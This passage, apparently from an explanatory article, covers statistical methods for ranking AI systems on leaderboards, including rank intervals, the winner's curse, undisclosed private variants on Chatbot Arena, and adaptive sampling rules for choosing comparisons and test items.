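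The first analysis treats 100 answers to the same question as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about questions outside the benchmark. The other two analyses show that the order of the models depends much more on the subject than on the wording. The wider sets are the right ones for a claim about general knowledge. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest certifying a lead only if it is significantly larger than a chosen margin, such as two percentage points, because with enough data even trivial gaps become significant.

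A buyer with a new task wants to know where a system would rank on that task. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compute a rank set for each existing task, then form a range from a low quantile of the sets' lower ends to a high quantile of their upper ends. This range reflects real variation between tasks, so adding more tasks doesn't shrink it. For 44 prediction models on the 51 data sets of the TabArena benchmark, the published ranges use settings that guarantee only 45% coverage, and stricter settings would make them wider.

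### Why bootstrapped ranks fail near ties

A common shortcut is to bootstrap the ranks instead of running pairwise tests. The analyst resamples the data with replacement, ranks the systems on the new sample, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the middle 95% of each system's ranks. According to Mogstad and colleagues, the OECD used this kind of bootstrap to produce the "range of ranks" it published for its PISA school tests.

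The method works when the true scores are far apart. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, showed that it fails when some are tied or nearly tied. Each resample adds noise to observed scores that already contain noise from the original sample. Suppose five systems have the same true score, but one happened to score one standard error above the other four. In a new test, it would be equally likely to finish in any of the five places, so its rank would have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. In the resamples, it keeps its lead on average, so its rank has a mean of 1.95 and a variance of only 1.4. The bootstrap therefore ranks the system too high and makes its position look too certain.

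Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. A chance lead between tied systems shrinks as the sample grows, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the lead is typically just as large relative to the noise.

Larger groups of tied systems make the errors worse. If 20 independent systems are tied, all have a true rank of 1, but the one with the lowest observed score would typically get a bootstrap interval from about 10th to 20th place. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with ties. Intervals built from pairwise tests covered the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

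Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw resamples much smaller than the original sample, so that the added noise is much larger than chance leads. They tried it on a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results. Resamples of 35.5% of the original size made the intervals 58% longer on average, and the longest covered 81% of the possible ranks. But the analyst must choose the resample size, and the method is reliable only if each true gap is either clearly larger than the noise or negligible.

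Mogstad and colleagues can still use a bootstrap because they apply it to the errors in the estimated gaps between systems' scores, which have a roughly normal distribution even when systems are tied. They then derive the ranks by counting.

### Ranks on the Arena leaderboard

In their 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues build a joint confidence region that contains all the true Bradley–Terry scores at once with about 95% probability. Each system's interval runs from its lowest to its highest score in this region. Its published rank is one plus the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above its own. This is the best rank consistent with the intervals, so with about 95% probability no system's published rank is worse than its true rank. They note that swapping the two ends of the intervals gives a guarantee in the other direction.

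Chiang and colleagues call this correction for multiple comparisons "technically required", because a rank depends on all the scores at once. But they found that it widened the intervals, and they reported both corrected and uncorrected intervals.

Much of that looseness comes from the shape of the region. A chi-square region is an ellipsoid that bounds every weighted combination of the scores at once, including many that have nothing to do with ranks. For 20 systems, it extends 5.5 standard errors on either side of each score, compared with 1.96 for an uncorrected 95% interval and 3.02 for each of 20 separate intervals with a Bonferroni correction. Klein and colleagues proposed rank sets from joint intervals of this simpler kind in 2020.

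Comparing intervals for scores is also less efficient than testing gaps. If two independent scores each have a standard error of s, their gap has a standard error of about 1.41s, because the two errors partly cancel on average. Requiring that the intervals don't overlap adds the two margins in full, which is equivalent to using a standard error of 2s. Mogstad and colleagues found in simulations that joint score intervals generally gave much larger rank sets than their own method.

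*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) takes an intermediate approach for rankings that combine human votes with a language model's judgments. It keeps the ellipsoid but certifies a pair if no point in the ellipsoid gives the two systems equal scores.

The table compares these rules for 20 independent systems with equal standard errors. The middle column gives the gap needed to separate two systems, measured in standard errors of a single score.

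| Rule for separating two systems | Gap needed | Chance of any false separation if all 20 are tied |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected test of the gap | 2.8 | 92% |
| Uncorrected 95% intervals don't overlap | 3.9 | 38% |
| Tukey's test of the gap | 5.0 | 5% |
| Bonferroni-corrected score intervals don't overlap | 6.0 | 0.4% |
| Ellipsoid contains no point of equality | 7.9 | below 0.001% |
| Intervals read off the ellipsoid don't overlap | 11.0 | below 0.001% |

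Arena has since changed its method and now gives each system a raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, and a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above the system's own. The worst is one plus the number of other systems whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. This is the same counting rule, with non-overlapping intervals in place of certified comparisons.

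The spread is a simultaneous rank set only if the intervals are corrected for multiple comparisons. Arena didn't specify this in its announcement, writing only that the scores and confidence intervals "remain unchanged", and the 2024 paper includes both corrected and uncorrected intervals.

With ordinary 95% intervals, the overlap rule is very cautious for a single pair. Two tied systems with independent, equally precise scores have non-overlapping intervals only about 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% for an ordinary test. The chance of wrongly separating at least one pair grows with the number of tied systems. With 20, the rule separates a pair whenever the highest and lowest scores are more than 3.92 standard errors apart. This happens about 38% of the time, and at least one rank spread is then wrong. With equally precise scores, the rule keeps the chance of such an error below 5% for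 up to five tied systems, but not for six.

Unequal numbers of votes weaken the rule further. If one system's standard error is four times the other's, the chance of falsely separating a tied pair rises from 0.6% to 1.7%. But Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the same battles aren't independent, so the error rate on Arena will differ from these figures.

Arena also tells readers that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". In the five-system example, A and D have overlapping rank sets although A is certified better, and the same can happen under Arena's rule. If the intervals of A and D are clearly separate but those of B and C overlap both, A's spread is 1 to 3 and D's includes rank 2. Under the announcement's definition, A and D would then be tied despite their separate intervals.

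Rank sets can be very wide in practice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026. The top system's rank set ran from 1 to 29, so the published intervals don't rule out that 28 other systems are better. The top five systems' sets contained 27 ranks on average. If the underlying intervals aren't corrected for multiple comparisons, simultaneous sets would probably be wider still. If they are corrected, testing the gaps between systems directly could make the sets narrower.

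## Why the top score is overstated

A leaderboard can put the best system first and still overstate how good it is. The top score is too high on average because a system is more likely to finish first when chance has raised its score, an effect called the winner's curse. Rank sets and corrected comparisons guard against a wrong order, but they don't remove this bias because they leave the scores unchanged.

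If a reader picks a system before seeing the results, its score is right on average because the errors balance out. They no longer do when the reader picks whichever system came first, so that system's score is too high on average.

### Ten equally good systems

Suppose ten systems have the same true score, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. For the highest error to equal x, one system must have an error of x and the other nine must have smaller ones. Measured in standard errors, the highest error therefore averages

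$$\int x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54$$

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that one system's error is below x. At 80% accuracy on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the winner's score is inflated by 2.8 points on average, to 82.8%, although no system's true accuracy is above 80%.

The inflation grows with the number of tied systems.

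| Tied systems | Inflation in standard errors | Inflation in points | Winner's ordinary 95% interval contains its true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 95% of the time |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 78% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 28% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 8% |

The score at the bottom of the table is understated. The last of the ten systems scores 77.2% on average. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern in league tables of neighbourhoods and firms.

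Testing every system on the same items reduces the inflation, because luck that systems share doesn't affect which one comes first. If every pair of systems' scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ). Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models, which would reduce the ten-system inflation from 2.8 points to between 2.3 and 1.5.

The top score is less overstated when the systems' true scores are further apart. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated two systems with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse system won 43% of the time, and the winning score was 1.2 points too high on average. When the true gap was ten points, the winning score was less than 0.01 points too high.

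### Estimating the inflation by resampling

Nobody knows in advance how many systems on a real leaderboard are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the inflation from the item scores, using a bootstrap whose samples are smaller than the benchmark. For a benchmark with N tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the systems' scores on each task together. The default m is N to the power 0.9, which is 268 for 500 tasks.
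2. Rank the systems on this sample. Take the one in first place and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier and exaggerate the inflation.
5. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

The same calculation gives an adjustment for every other place. The samples are smaller because, as Hall and Miller explained for bootstrapped ranks, a full-sized resample preserves too much of a chance lead between tied systems.

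Xu and colleagues applied the method to a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 systems and 500 tasks. Two systems shared first place with 79.2%, and correcting for the estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowers their scores to 78.3%. The inflation is only half a standard error, far less than ten independent tied systems would produce. But it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025.

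The same samples show how often each system takes each place. Xu and colleagues publish these frequencies alongside the score adjustments in a report called RULER. For each system, they find a range of places that covers at least 80% of the samples. Starting from the top, they add systems to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one place. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 systems with 80% ranges and 29 with 99% ranges. Each range applies to one system on its own, so the tiers don't have the joint guarantee that simultaneous rank sets provide.

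To check the adjustments, the researchers randomly split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. They ranked the systems and estimated the inflation on one half, then scored the same systems on the other. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after it. Halving a benchmark makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large, so the 2.38 figure is higher than it would be for the full benchmarks. The 0.73 figure is an average of error sizes regardless of direction, so some of it may come from adjustments that were too large.

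The proof that the method works assumes that systems fall into tiers, with exactly equal true scores within each tier and clear gaps between tiers. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization, since real systems are more likely to be close than identical. In their two-system simulation, the adjustment reduced the inflation from 1.2 points to 0.2 when the true gap was half a point. When the gap was ten points, it subtracted almost 0.2 points although there was practically no inflation to correct.

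### An interval for the winner

The bootstrap estimates how much the first-place score is inflated on average, whichever system comes first. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) instead provides an estimate and a confidence interval for the true score of the particular system that won.

Suppose A has beaten B. If B's score is held fixed, A wins only when it scores higher, so across repeated evaluations that A wins, its score follows a bell curve with the part below B's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true score that would put A's observed score at the median of this truncated curve. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true score that would put A's observed score at the 97.5th percentile, and the upper end is the true score that would put it at the 2.5th.

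In the table below, A scored 80% on 500 items and the two systems' errors are independent. The ordinary interval for A would be 76.5% to 83.5% in every row.

| A's lead over B | Corrected estimate for A | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 points | 79.9% | 75.8% to 83.5% |
| 1.8 points | 79.4% | 73.0% to 83.5% |
| 0.9 points | 78.1% | 66.7% to 83.2% |

The correction almost disappears when the top system has a clear lead, but the interval becomes very wide when the top scores are close, as they usually are on a leaderboard. When systems tie exactly for first place, as on SWE-bench Verified, the method gives no finite estimate.

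*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains why the conditional approach is weak when the top two systems are close. Suppose an evaluator tests whether each of n systems exceeds a fixed standard. Bonferroni compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/n, while the conditional approach compares it with 0.05 times the next smallest. If the runner-up's p-value is nearly as small as the winner's, the conditional test can't show that the winner exceeds the standard.

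Simultaneous 95% intervals for all the systems' scores avoid the problem. The winner's interval runs from 76.0% to 84.0% with two systems and from 75.0% to 85.0% with ten, no matter how close the top scores are. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid, which applies the conditional method inside a slightly wider simultaneous interval and so is never wider than that interval. In their simulations with 10 and 50 candidates, the hybrid intervals always had a shorter median length than the simultaneous ones. The hybrid looks like the best of these choices for a leaderboard where several systems score close to the top.

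The conditional interval has a stronger guarantee because it is right 95% of the time in the cases where a given system wins, even if that system is weak. The other two are right 95% of the time on average over all possible winners, and they can fail much more often when a weak system wins by luck.

None of this is necessary if an evaluator picks the winner on one set of items and scores it on fresh ones, because the second score has no selection bias and the ordinary interval is valid. Andrews and colleagues object that splitting a fixed data set leaves less data for choosing the winner. An operator who can write new items avoids that trade-off, though new items cost money.

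### Variants that never reach the table

These statistical corrections account only for the systems in the table. If a developer tests 20 versions of a system in private and publishes only the best score, the corrections omit the other 19 versions, which readers can't see.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this was happening on Arena. Developers could enter unreleased variants under codenames and didn't have to publish every result. The researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous systems to identify their developers. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because they rely on the systems' answers. But LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside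 some 400 public systems, so private testing was certainly common.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own systems on the leaderboard. To measure the benefit of private testing, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere system. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four systems between them. Two variants of a larger system scored 1059 and 1097, with nine systems between them.

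Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but it doesn't answer the objection. Ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse, because picking the highest score favors systems whose errors happened to be upward. With scores this imprecise, publishing only the higher score of two identical copies inflates it by about 6 points on average.

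The main dispute is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who picks the best of 20 variants and found a gain of about 50 points. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, responded to an earlier figure of more than 100. In it, Arena objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this width determines the result. Arena also objects that the simulation combines two effects. Some variants really are better, and helping developers find them is one purpose of a benchmark. Only the part of the gain that comes from noise is bias. In Arena's own simulation of identical variants, noise added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

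Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible. A score from 3,000 evenly matched battles has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical copies of a system would be roughly 14 points too high. But 11 points is not negligible on this leaderboard, where the first system led the second by 7 points in November 2026.

Arena adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the score had 2,000 new votes. But if the 3,000 old votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new ones reduce an 11-point bias only to about 7 points. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove the bias.

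The defence that a developer chose a truly better variant also requires the developer to release that variant. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. Arena's April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released systems are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ.

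Arena disputed several other points:

- On access, Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured developers knew about private testing, and they found no private variants from academic laboratories. Arena says any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it tested nine for Cohere in 2025.
- On disclosure, the researchers call the policy unstated. Arena says it has published rules for unreleased systems since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear on this.
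- On open systems, Arena objects to a figure of 8.8% for their share and gives 40.9%. Most of the difference is a matter of definition. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% of the data for fully open-source systems and another 29.7% for those with only downloadable weights, which makes 38.6% together.

To correct statistically for unreported variants, an analyst would need the number of variants, their scores, the precision of each score and the correlations between their errors. The analyst could then treat the hidden variants as extra rows in the table and apply the methods above. If only the number is public, a Bonferroni correction still works. For 27 variants, it widens the interval from 1.96 to 3.11 standard errors on either side. If the number is also secret, an analyst can't tell from the published data how much to subtract, and the released system needs a fresh evaluation. Singh and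 colleagues recommend publishing every score, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

### Tuning on the feedback

Developers can also use the results to build their next version. On Arena, they get user prompts as well as scores, and some get far more of this data than others. Singh and colleagues found that the most heavily sampled systems from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best systems more often, regardless of developer, to improve visitors' experience. More votes make a score more precise and don't by themselves inflate it, but using earlier results to decide which systems get more votes causes a separate bias.

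To test how much the extra data help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model with different shares of Arena data in the training set. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, the win rate against a reference system rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Scores on MMLU did not improve. Arena objects that a language model judged these answers, so the result doesn't measure a gain in human votes. That is a fair objection to the 26-point figure, but the experiment still shows that training on a leaderboard's prompts can raise scores on similar prompts without a general improvement.

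People can cheat a fixed test using only the scores they receive. Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* for prediction competitions, where participants submit answers to a hidden test and see their score each time. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. A participant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps those that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The combined answers will score about 61% on this test but will do no better than guessing on any other.

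Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits what participants can learn from each submission. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the score beats the participant's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes.

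The proof counts the possible histories of feedback. A participant's next submission can depend only on the feedback so far, so if there are few possible histories, only a few different submissions could ever occur. A Bonferroni-style argument then bounds the error for all of them at once. For k submissions on n questions, the error in the best displayed score grows at most like the cube root of log(kn)/n. Under ordinary feedback, the error from the random-answer attack grows like √(k/n), which is much faster in k.

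This guarantee is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions on 4,000 questions, the published formula allows an error of about 22 percentage points. The practical evidence for the Ladder comes from experiments with a version that sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt call this rule a heuristic because it tests repeatedly without correcting for the repetition. When they attacked a test of 4,000 questions, the rule left only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

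A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder's defence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a guarantee that requires test data in proportion to the number of accounts. Codenames on Arena would have the same effect as extra accounts if each variant had its own Ladder, so an operator would need to run one Ladder per developer. The Ladder also restricts only scores, so it could not stop developers from training on the prompts their systems receive.

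## Rules for choosing what to evaluate next

The errors described so far arise even when an operator plans the whole evaluation in advance. With a sampling rule, the operator instead chooses what to evaluate next after each result. The best rule depends on what the operator wants to learn, because votes that answer one question may barely help with another.

### Five goals on one leaderboard

Suppose a battle leaderboard has these ratings on the Elo scale. The intervals differ in width because some systems have had more votes than others.

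| System | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1492 to 1508 |
| B | 1492 | 1487 to 1497 |
| C | 1484 | 1464 to 1504 |
| D | 1470 | 1459 to 1481 |
| E | 1467 | 1455 to 1479 |

The next vote can go to any of ten pairs, and five common goals lead to five different choices.

| Goal | Next pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow intervals for every system | C and E | Their intervals are the widest |
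| Find the best system | A and C | A leads, and C's interval reaches higher than that of any other rival |
| Find the top three | C and D | C could most easily drop out of the top three, and D could most easily enter it |
| Find the full order | D and E | Theirs is the least certain order of any two neighbours |
| Satisfy visitors | A and B | They have the highest ratings |

The sampling rule limits which conclusions the data can support later. If the rule is designed only to find the best system, it soon stops sampling D and E, so their order stays uncertain even after thousands more votes. A rule designed only to please visitors collects few votes on C, although C could be better than A.

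### Finding the best system

Three standard algorithms search for the best system when each evaluation gives one system a score. Each includes a stopping rule and limits the probability of naming the wrong system.

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour proposed successive elimination in 2002:

1. Evaluate every remaining system on one more item.
2. Compute an interval for each system's true score, wide enough to allow for the number of systems and for repeated checking.
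3. Drop any system whose interval lies entirely below the leader's.
4. Repeat until one system remains.

LUCB, named after lower and upper confidence bounds, puts more effort into the leader. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues published it in 2012:

1. Find the system with the highest average score so far.
2. Among the others, find the challenger, which is the system whose interval reaches highest.
3. Evaluate both once more.
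4. Stop when the leader's interval lies entirely above the challenger's.

To find the top k systems, LUCB evaluates the system in the current top k with the lowest lower confidence bound and the system outside it with the highest upper confidence bound. This rule selected C and D in the example above.

Track-and-Stop, which Garivier and Kaufmann published in 2016, works out how to divide the evaluations. For equally noisy systems, the evidence that A is better than a rival r grows in proportion to

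$$\frac{w_A\,w_r}{w_A+w_r}\,(\mu_A-\mu_r)^2$$

where w is a system's share of the evaluations and μ is its true score. The best division makes this quantity as large as possible for the rival where it is smallest. Since nobody knows the true scores, the algorithm keeps updating its estimate:

1. Treat the current averages as the true scores and compute the best division.
2. Evaluate the system that is furthest below its share. If some system has had very few evaluations, evaluate that one first, so that an unlucky start can't exclude it for good.
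3. Stop when a likelihood-ratio test rejects, for every rival, the hypothesis that the rival is at least as good as the leader.

As the permitted error probability approaches zero, no algorithm with the same guarantee needs fewer evaluations on average.

The table shows the results of applying the three algorithms to five equally noisy systems with true scores of 84, 81, 80, 77 and 70. It ignores the effect of luck in the early rounds. The last column compares each algorithm's total with the total from sampling every system equally under the same stopping test.

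| | A (84) | B (81) | C (80) | D (77) | E (70) | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Successive elimination | 36% | 36% | 20% | 7% | 2% | 56% |
| LUCB | 50% | 34% | 13% | 3% | 1% | 49% |
| Track-and-Stop | 41% | 38% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 50% |

The saving comes from systems that are far behind. If all four rivals scored 81, successive elimination would save nothing and Track-and-Stop only 10%. If A and B were exactly tied, the algorithms would usually never stop, so evaluators often accept any system within a chosen margin of the best.

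When systems are tested on shared items, successive elimination lets the evaluator use paired differences throughout, because all the surviving systems have answered the same items. The table doesn't include this advantage. With a correlation of 0.5 between systems' scores, pairing halves the number of items needed. The other two algorithms give systems different numbers of items, so only part of their data can be paired.

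### What "best" means when preferences form a cycle

With pairwise battles, there may be no single best system. In the next example, each cell gives the percentage of battles the row system wins against the column system.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Opponents beaten | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52 | 52 | 52 | 40 | 3 | 49% |
| B | 48 | – | 80 | 45 | 75 | 2 | 62% |
| C | 48 | 20 | – | 57 | 55 | 2 | 45% |
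| D | 48 | 55 | 43 | – | 54 | 2 | 50% |
| E | 60 | 25 | 45 | 46 | – | 1 | 44% |

A beats B, B beats E, and E beats A. Voting theory offers three definitions of a winner:

- A Condorcet winner beats every other system more than half the time. Here every system loses to at least one other, so there is none.
- A Copeland winner beats the largest number of opponents. A is the Copeland winner, although it wins fewer than half its battles on average.
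- A Borda winner has the highest average win rate against all the others. B is the Borda winner, although A and D both beat it.

Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda order when every pair has the same number of battles. The best-fitting scores make each system's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, so a system with more wins must get a higher score. Chiang and colleagues define their true scores for an equal mix of pairs, so the Chatbot Arena ranking estimates a Borda order.

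Adding a new system can change the Borda order of the existing ones. In the example, adding a copy of C would raise A's average to 49.6% and lower D's to 48.6%, which would put A above D. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, remains the winner unless a new system beats it.

### Dueling bandits and ranking by win counts

A dueling bandit is a bandit problem in which each pull compares two arms and reveals only which one won. Yue and colleagues introduced the problem in 2009, with search engines as a main application. A search engine has to learn which results people prefer while still serving them well, so algorithms are usually judged by how often they show something worse than the best option.

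One well-known algorithm, which Zoghi and colleagues published in 2014, looks for a Condorcet winner:

1. For every pair, compute an upper limit on the probability that the first system beats the second.
2. Choose a candidate that could still beat every other system, meaning that all its upper limits are at least 50%.
3. Choose as its opponent the system with the highest upper limit on its probability of beating the candidate.
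4. Collect a vote and repeat.

Once the winner is nearly certain, the algorithm mostly pairs that system with itself. This suits a search engine but gives a leaderboard no information. In the cyclic example, eventually no system would qualify in step 2. Other dueling-bandit algorithms search for the Copeland or Borda winner instead.

Heckel, Shah, Ramchandran and Wainwright (2019) rank systems by their Borda scores. Their method sorts systems into groups of chosen sizes, such as a top ten and the rest, and produces a full order if each group contains one system.

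1. Give each undecided system a battle against an opponent drawn at random from the whole table.
2. Update the share of these battles that the system has won.
3. When that share is clearly on one side of a boundary between groups, place the system on that side.
4. Continue until every system has a group.

A system that already has a group can still serve as an opponent, because the Borda score is an average over the whole table.

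The method doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it works even with cyclic preferences. Heckel and colleagues proved that the number of battles it needs is within logarithmic factors of the minimum possible, and that assuming a Bradley–Terry model could reduce the number by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no win probability is close to 0 or 1. An operator who doubts the model can therefore drop it with a limited theoretical increase in battles, though in practice a logarithmic factor can still mean several times as many. Close systems need many battles under any method. For example, separating A's 49% from D's 50% would take about 19,000 battles for each system even in a single planned test.

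### Translation contests and text generation

Researchers in language technology were choosing comparisons adaptively well before chatbot leaderboards existed. For years, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) ranked the translation systems in its annual contest by asking people to compare their output. In 2014, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme adapted TrueSkill to this task from its original use, matching players on Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service.

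TrueSkill represents each system's skill as a bell curve centered on the current estimate, with a width that shows the uncertainty. After each comparison, the winner's curve moves up and the loser's moves down. A curve moves further when the result is more surprising or the system's skill is more uncertain. To choose the next comparison, the method starts with a system whose skill is very uncertain and favours opponents likely to tie with it.

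Sakaguchi and colleagues found that TrueSkill was more accurate than other recent ranking models and that choosing pairs this way significantly reduced the number of judgments needed. WMT used TrueSkill for its official rankings until 2017, when it began asking people to rate each translation separately. With separate ratings, an adaptive method chooses which system to rate next, as the bandit method of Zouhar and colleagues does.

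Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) tested 13 dueling-bandit algorithms for finding the top system with as few human judgments as possible. On 13 data sets from five text-generation tasks, the algorithms needed 80% fewer judgments than sampling all pairs equally.

Adding automatic quality scores reduced the number of human judgments by a further 89%, to a few hundred. Weak systems were dropped based on these scores before any person saw them, and people judged only the examples where the scores were uncertain. The extra saving depends on the scores agreeing with people, because human judges never see a good system that has already been dropped. Both savings apply only to finding first place, so they don't show that a few hundred judgments are enough for a full ranking.

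### Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule

Chiang and colleagues proposed a rule that aims for narrow intervals. It samples a pair a with probability

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}}$$

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and σ̂² is the estimated variance that each vote adds to the estimate of the pair's win rate. The first term is the current standard error and the second is the standard error after one more vote, so the rule favours pairs where another vote would shrink the interval most. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other 400, the pair with 100 is about eight times as likely to be chosen next.

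To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from those scores. They measured how many votes it took to estimate the win matrix, which lists every pair's win rate, and how many it took to estimate the scores.

| Target | Random sampling | Chatbot Arena's rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win matrix, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 votes | 4,400 votes | 35% |
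| Bradley–Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 votes | 16,400 votes | 5% |

The leaderboard ranks systems by their scores, so the 5% saving is the relevant one. It is probably small because the rule minimises uncertainty about individual pairs. The model estimates a system's score from its battles against all opponents, so a pair with few votes may add little uncertainty to that score. The target precision was also coarse, since a difference of 0.3 in Bradley–Terry score is about 52 Elo points, twice the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026.

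### Sampling close opponents

A more direct way to estimate the scores precisely is to match systems of similar strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one battle is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability that the first system wins. This is highest when p is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict.

| Rating gap | Stronger system wins | Information, relative to an even match |
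|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 100% |
| 26 points | 54% | 99% |
| 100 points | 64% | 92% |
| 200 points | 76% | 73% |
| 400 points | 91% | 33% |

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a leaderboard that collects votes inside two consumer apps. A new system first plays a batch of battles against the system in the middle of the table. If it wins, it next plays the middle system of the upper half, and if it loses, the middle system of the lower half. This continues until fewer than three candidate places remain or a batch ends close to even. After that, the system mainly plays opponents whose ratings are within a set distance of its own, with priority for pairs that have had few battles.

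In simulations with 100 systems spread over 1,000 rating points, this reduced the total variance of the ratings by 37% compared with random pairing when there were 10,000 battles, and by 32% when there were a million. In a related simulation, ratings were most accurate when opponents were within about 150 points of each other. Narrower limits made the ratings less accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak links between distant parts of the table, which are then connected only through long chains of other systems.

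Choosing close opponents mainly saves votes that would otherwise go to mismatches, so much of its benefit comes from the wide spread of ratings. Among systems as close as Arena's top ten, almost any opponent provides nearly as much information as an evenly matched one.

### What Arena does now

Arena has changed how it chooses pairs several times. At the launch in 2023, Chiang and colleagues first paired systems they expected to be evenly matched, then switched to uniform sampling to cover the leaderboard better. By January 2024 the site was again collecting more votes on pairs of similar strength.

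In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that the published 2024 rule "appears not to be respected or implemented in practice" and urged Arena to return to it. They argued that the rule would direct votes to uncertain pairs instead of favouring large developers' systems. Arena replied that it was favouring the best systems for its visitors' sake.

Arena's current policy makes a public system's chance of selection "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for user experience. At least one system in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public systems. The policy gives no formula for the adjustments, so outsiders can't calculate how likely each battle was.

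Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two further changes. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to common kinds of battle when calculating scores, which made the intervals wider. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary one-system chats that it converts into battles. In the experiment behind this change, Arena converted 10% of one-system chats and picked the two systems for each battle at random.

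Arena therefore currently samples uniformly, with discretionary adjustments. It resembles a bandit algorithm mainly in showing leading systems more often, which helps visitors more than it improves the ranking. But past results still influence which systems get votes, and that is enough to affect an ordinary significance test.

### Choosing test items

On a fixed benchmark, an evaluator can choose which items to run as well as which systems to test. Adaptive school exams do this by giving harder questions to stronger students. A question that almost all students at a given level get right, or almost all get wrong, reveals little about any one of them.

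Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the method from right-or-wrong answers to scores between 0 and 1, such as ratings of a summary or translation. They assume that a system with ability θ has an expected score on an item of difficulty b of

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

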